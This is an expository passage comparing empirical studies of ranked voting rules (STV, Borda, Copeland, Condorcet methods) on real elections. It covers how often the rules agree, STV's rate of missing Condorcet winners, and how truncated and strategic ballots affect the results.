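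McCune and McCune compared a longer list of rules on more than 200 American elections in *Does the choice of preferential voting method matter?* (2024). The rules were plurality, a run-off between the top two, STV, a rule that elects the Condorcet winner, Bucklin voting (which adds second places to first places, and so on, until somebody has a majority) and two versions of the Borda count. They concluded that the choice of rule matters less often than much of the theory suggests. Fox and Bruyns report that plurality and one version of the Borda count disagreed most often, but still picked the same winner about 76 per cent of the time. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* covers about 4,000 real elections, roughly half of them political, and rates STV and the rules that elect Condorcet winners as the best performers.

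*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) finds that when there is no Condorcet winner, the Borda count often agrees with Copeland's rule, and STV often agrees with plurality. Borda and Copeland both use all of a candidate's head-to-head contests, while STV and plurality both start by counting first places. The average agreement between rules is 0.27 to 0.48 lower in these elections than in the whole collection, on a scale where 1 means that two rules always agree. Many of these elections are rankings of cities, with no voters in the usual sense.

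### Counting STV's misses

Published rates for how often STV passes over a Condorcet winner differ mostly because they divide nearly the same misses by different totals.

| Study | Elections it covers | Misses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCune and McCune | 146 with a Condorcet winner and no majority of first places | Burlington | 0.7% |
| Graham-Squire and McCune | 181 of the same kind | Burlington, Alaska | 1.1% |
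| Todd and Volić | 536 with a Condorcet winner, including easy ones | Burlington, Alaska | 0.4% |

The first study came before the Alaska election. Graham-Squire and McCune added that election and others, but still left out races in which a candidate won a majority of first places, because STV cannot fail in those. They estimate that at least 100 such races had taken place, and including them would lower the rate to about 0.7 per cent. Todd and Volić include such races. They discuss Burlington and Alaska as cases in which STV failed, and the rate in the table is based on the assumption that their collection contains no others.

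Truncated ballots can also create or remove a miss, because all these counts leave voters out of contests between candidates they didn't rank. *Candidate Moderation* calculates that if about 8,500 more of Palin's supporters in Alaska had ranked nobody else, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner. STV would still have elected Peltola, but the election would no longer have counted as a miss.

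Two misses are also too few to give a precise rate. If the 181 elections were independent draws from a larger population, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 3.9 per cent, which includes the 3.7 per cent that impartial culture gives for three candidates. The averaged Borda count missed 12 of the 191 Condorcet winners who lacked a majority of first places, or 6.3 per cent, which is not decisively below the 9.9 per cent for random ballots either. Real and random elections differ much more clearly in how often they produce cycles. Only two of the 193 American elections without a majority favourite lacked a Condorcet winner, compared with 9 per cent of random elections with three candidates and 25 per cent with five.

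### Why real elections agree more often

Under impartial culture, random ballots make contests very close, with a typical margin of about √n votes among n voters. The American elections that Ding and colleagues examined had about 75,000 voters on average, so a typical margin under this model would be around 270 votes, or less than half of one per cent. Most real contests have much wider margins.

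In a large electorate, even a slight tilt in opinion is enough to make the four rules agree. Suppose 10,000 people vote, and 500 of them rank the candidates ABC while the rest rank them at random. A's expected lead over B is 500 votes, about five times the random variation. A's expected Borda lead over B is 500 points, between three and four times the random variation, and A should get about 3,670 first places, against 3,170 each for B and C. All four rules will almost certainly elect A. With 100 voters and the same 5 per cent tilt, A's expected lead is only 5 votes and the random variation is about 10, so chance can easily reverse it. This helps to explain why small online polls lack a Condorcet winner so much more often than public elections do.

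Public elections also tend to have few serious candidates. The American elections in Todd and Volić's collection had five candidates on average, but *Candidate Moderation* mentions no known single-seat STV election in which five or more could have won. Candidates with no chance of winning rarely change the result under STV or maximin, so a race with six candidates may behave like one with two or three. The rules could disagree more often than these figures suggest in a town that attracted more strong candidates.

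### How the ballots might change

Truncated ballots make the four rules agree more often than they would on complete ballots. If every voter names only one candidate, all four rules elect the plurality winner. McCune and Wilson put the typical share of such ballots in American elections at 35 per cent. We don't know how those voters would have ranked the other candidates, and their full rankings could have revealed a cycle or a different Condorcet winner.

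Voters might also rank candidates differently under another rule. Under the Borda count, they would have more reason to bury a strong rival, and parties would have more reason to nominate clones. Fox and Bruyns acknowledge that voters filled in the ballots they studied for STV. *Candidate Moderation* suggests that under a rule that elects the Condorcet winner, candidates on either side of a popular centrist might urge their supporters to rank nobody else, so that the centrist gets fewer second choices. Palin urged her supporters to do this in Alaska, and 36 per cent of them ranked only her, even though they had no reason to under STV.
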